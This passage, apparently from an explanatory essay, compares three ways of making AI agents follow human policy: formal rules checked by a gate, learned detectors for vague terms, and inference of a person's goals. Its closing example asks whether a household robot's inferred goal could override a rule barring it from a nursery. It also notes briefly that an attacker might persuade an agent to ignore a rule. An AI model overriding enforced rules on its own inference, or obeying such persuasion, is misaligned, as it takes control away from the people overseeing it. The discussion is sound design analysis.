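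Translating a policy into formal rules removes one serious fault of the learned route. As long as every action passes through the gate, an agent can't break a rule even if it forgets the rule or an attacker persuades it to ignore it. Translation also makes interpretation more consistent, because a language model translates the policy once and people can correct the result. But any condition missing from the policy will also be missing from the rules.

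With learned atoms, people don't have to define "pedestrian" or "sensitive", which is the hardest part of writing many rules in logic. Unclear cases remain, but the detector now classifies them. People can measure how often its output matches their judgment, which they couldn't do with an undefined word, but they can't inspect its criteria clause by clause.

Only goal inference tries to recover conditions that nobody stated. It replaces a literal reading with an estimate of the person's goal, which can change as the person speaks and acts. The estimate can still be wrong, and the "remove duplicates" example shows that a better theory of conversation can increase confidence in a mistake.

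A household robot could use all three, but its designers would have to decide which takes priority when they conflict. Suppose the robot correctly infers that the parents want someone to lift the blanket from the sleeping baby's face. A gate that enforces G(b → ¬n) will stop it at the nursery door. If the inference can override the gate, the robot can help the baby, but it can also enter whenever it wrongly infers that the parents would want it to. The family could add an exception for blankets and a learned detector to recognise them, but they would then have to decide how many false alarms to accept during naps.
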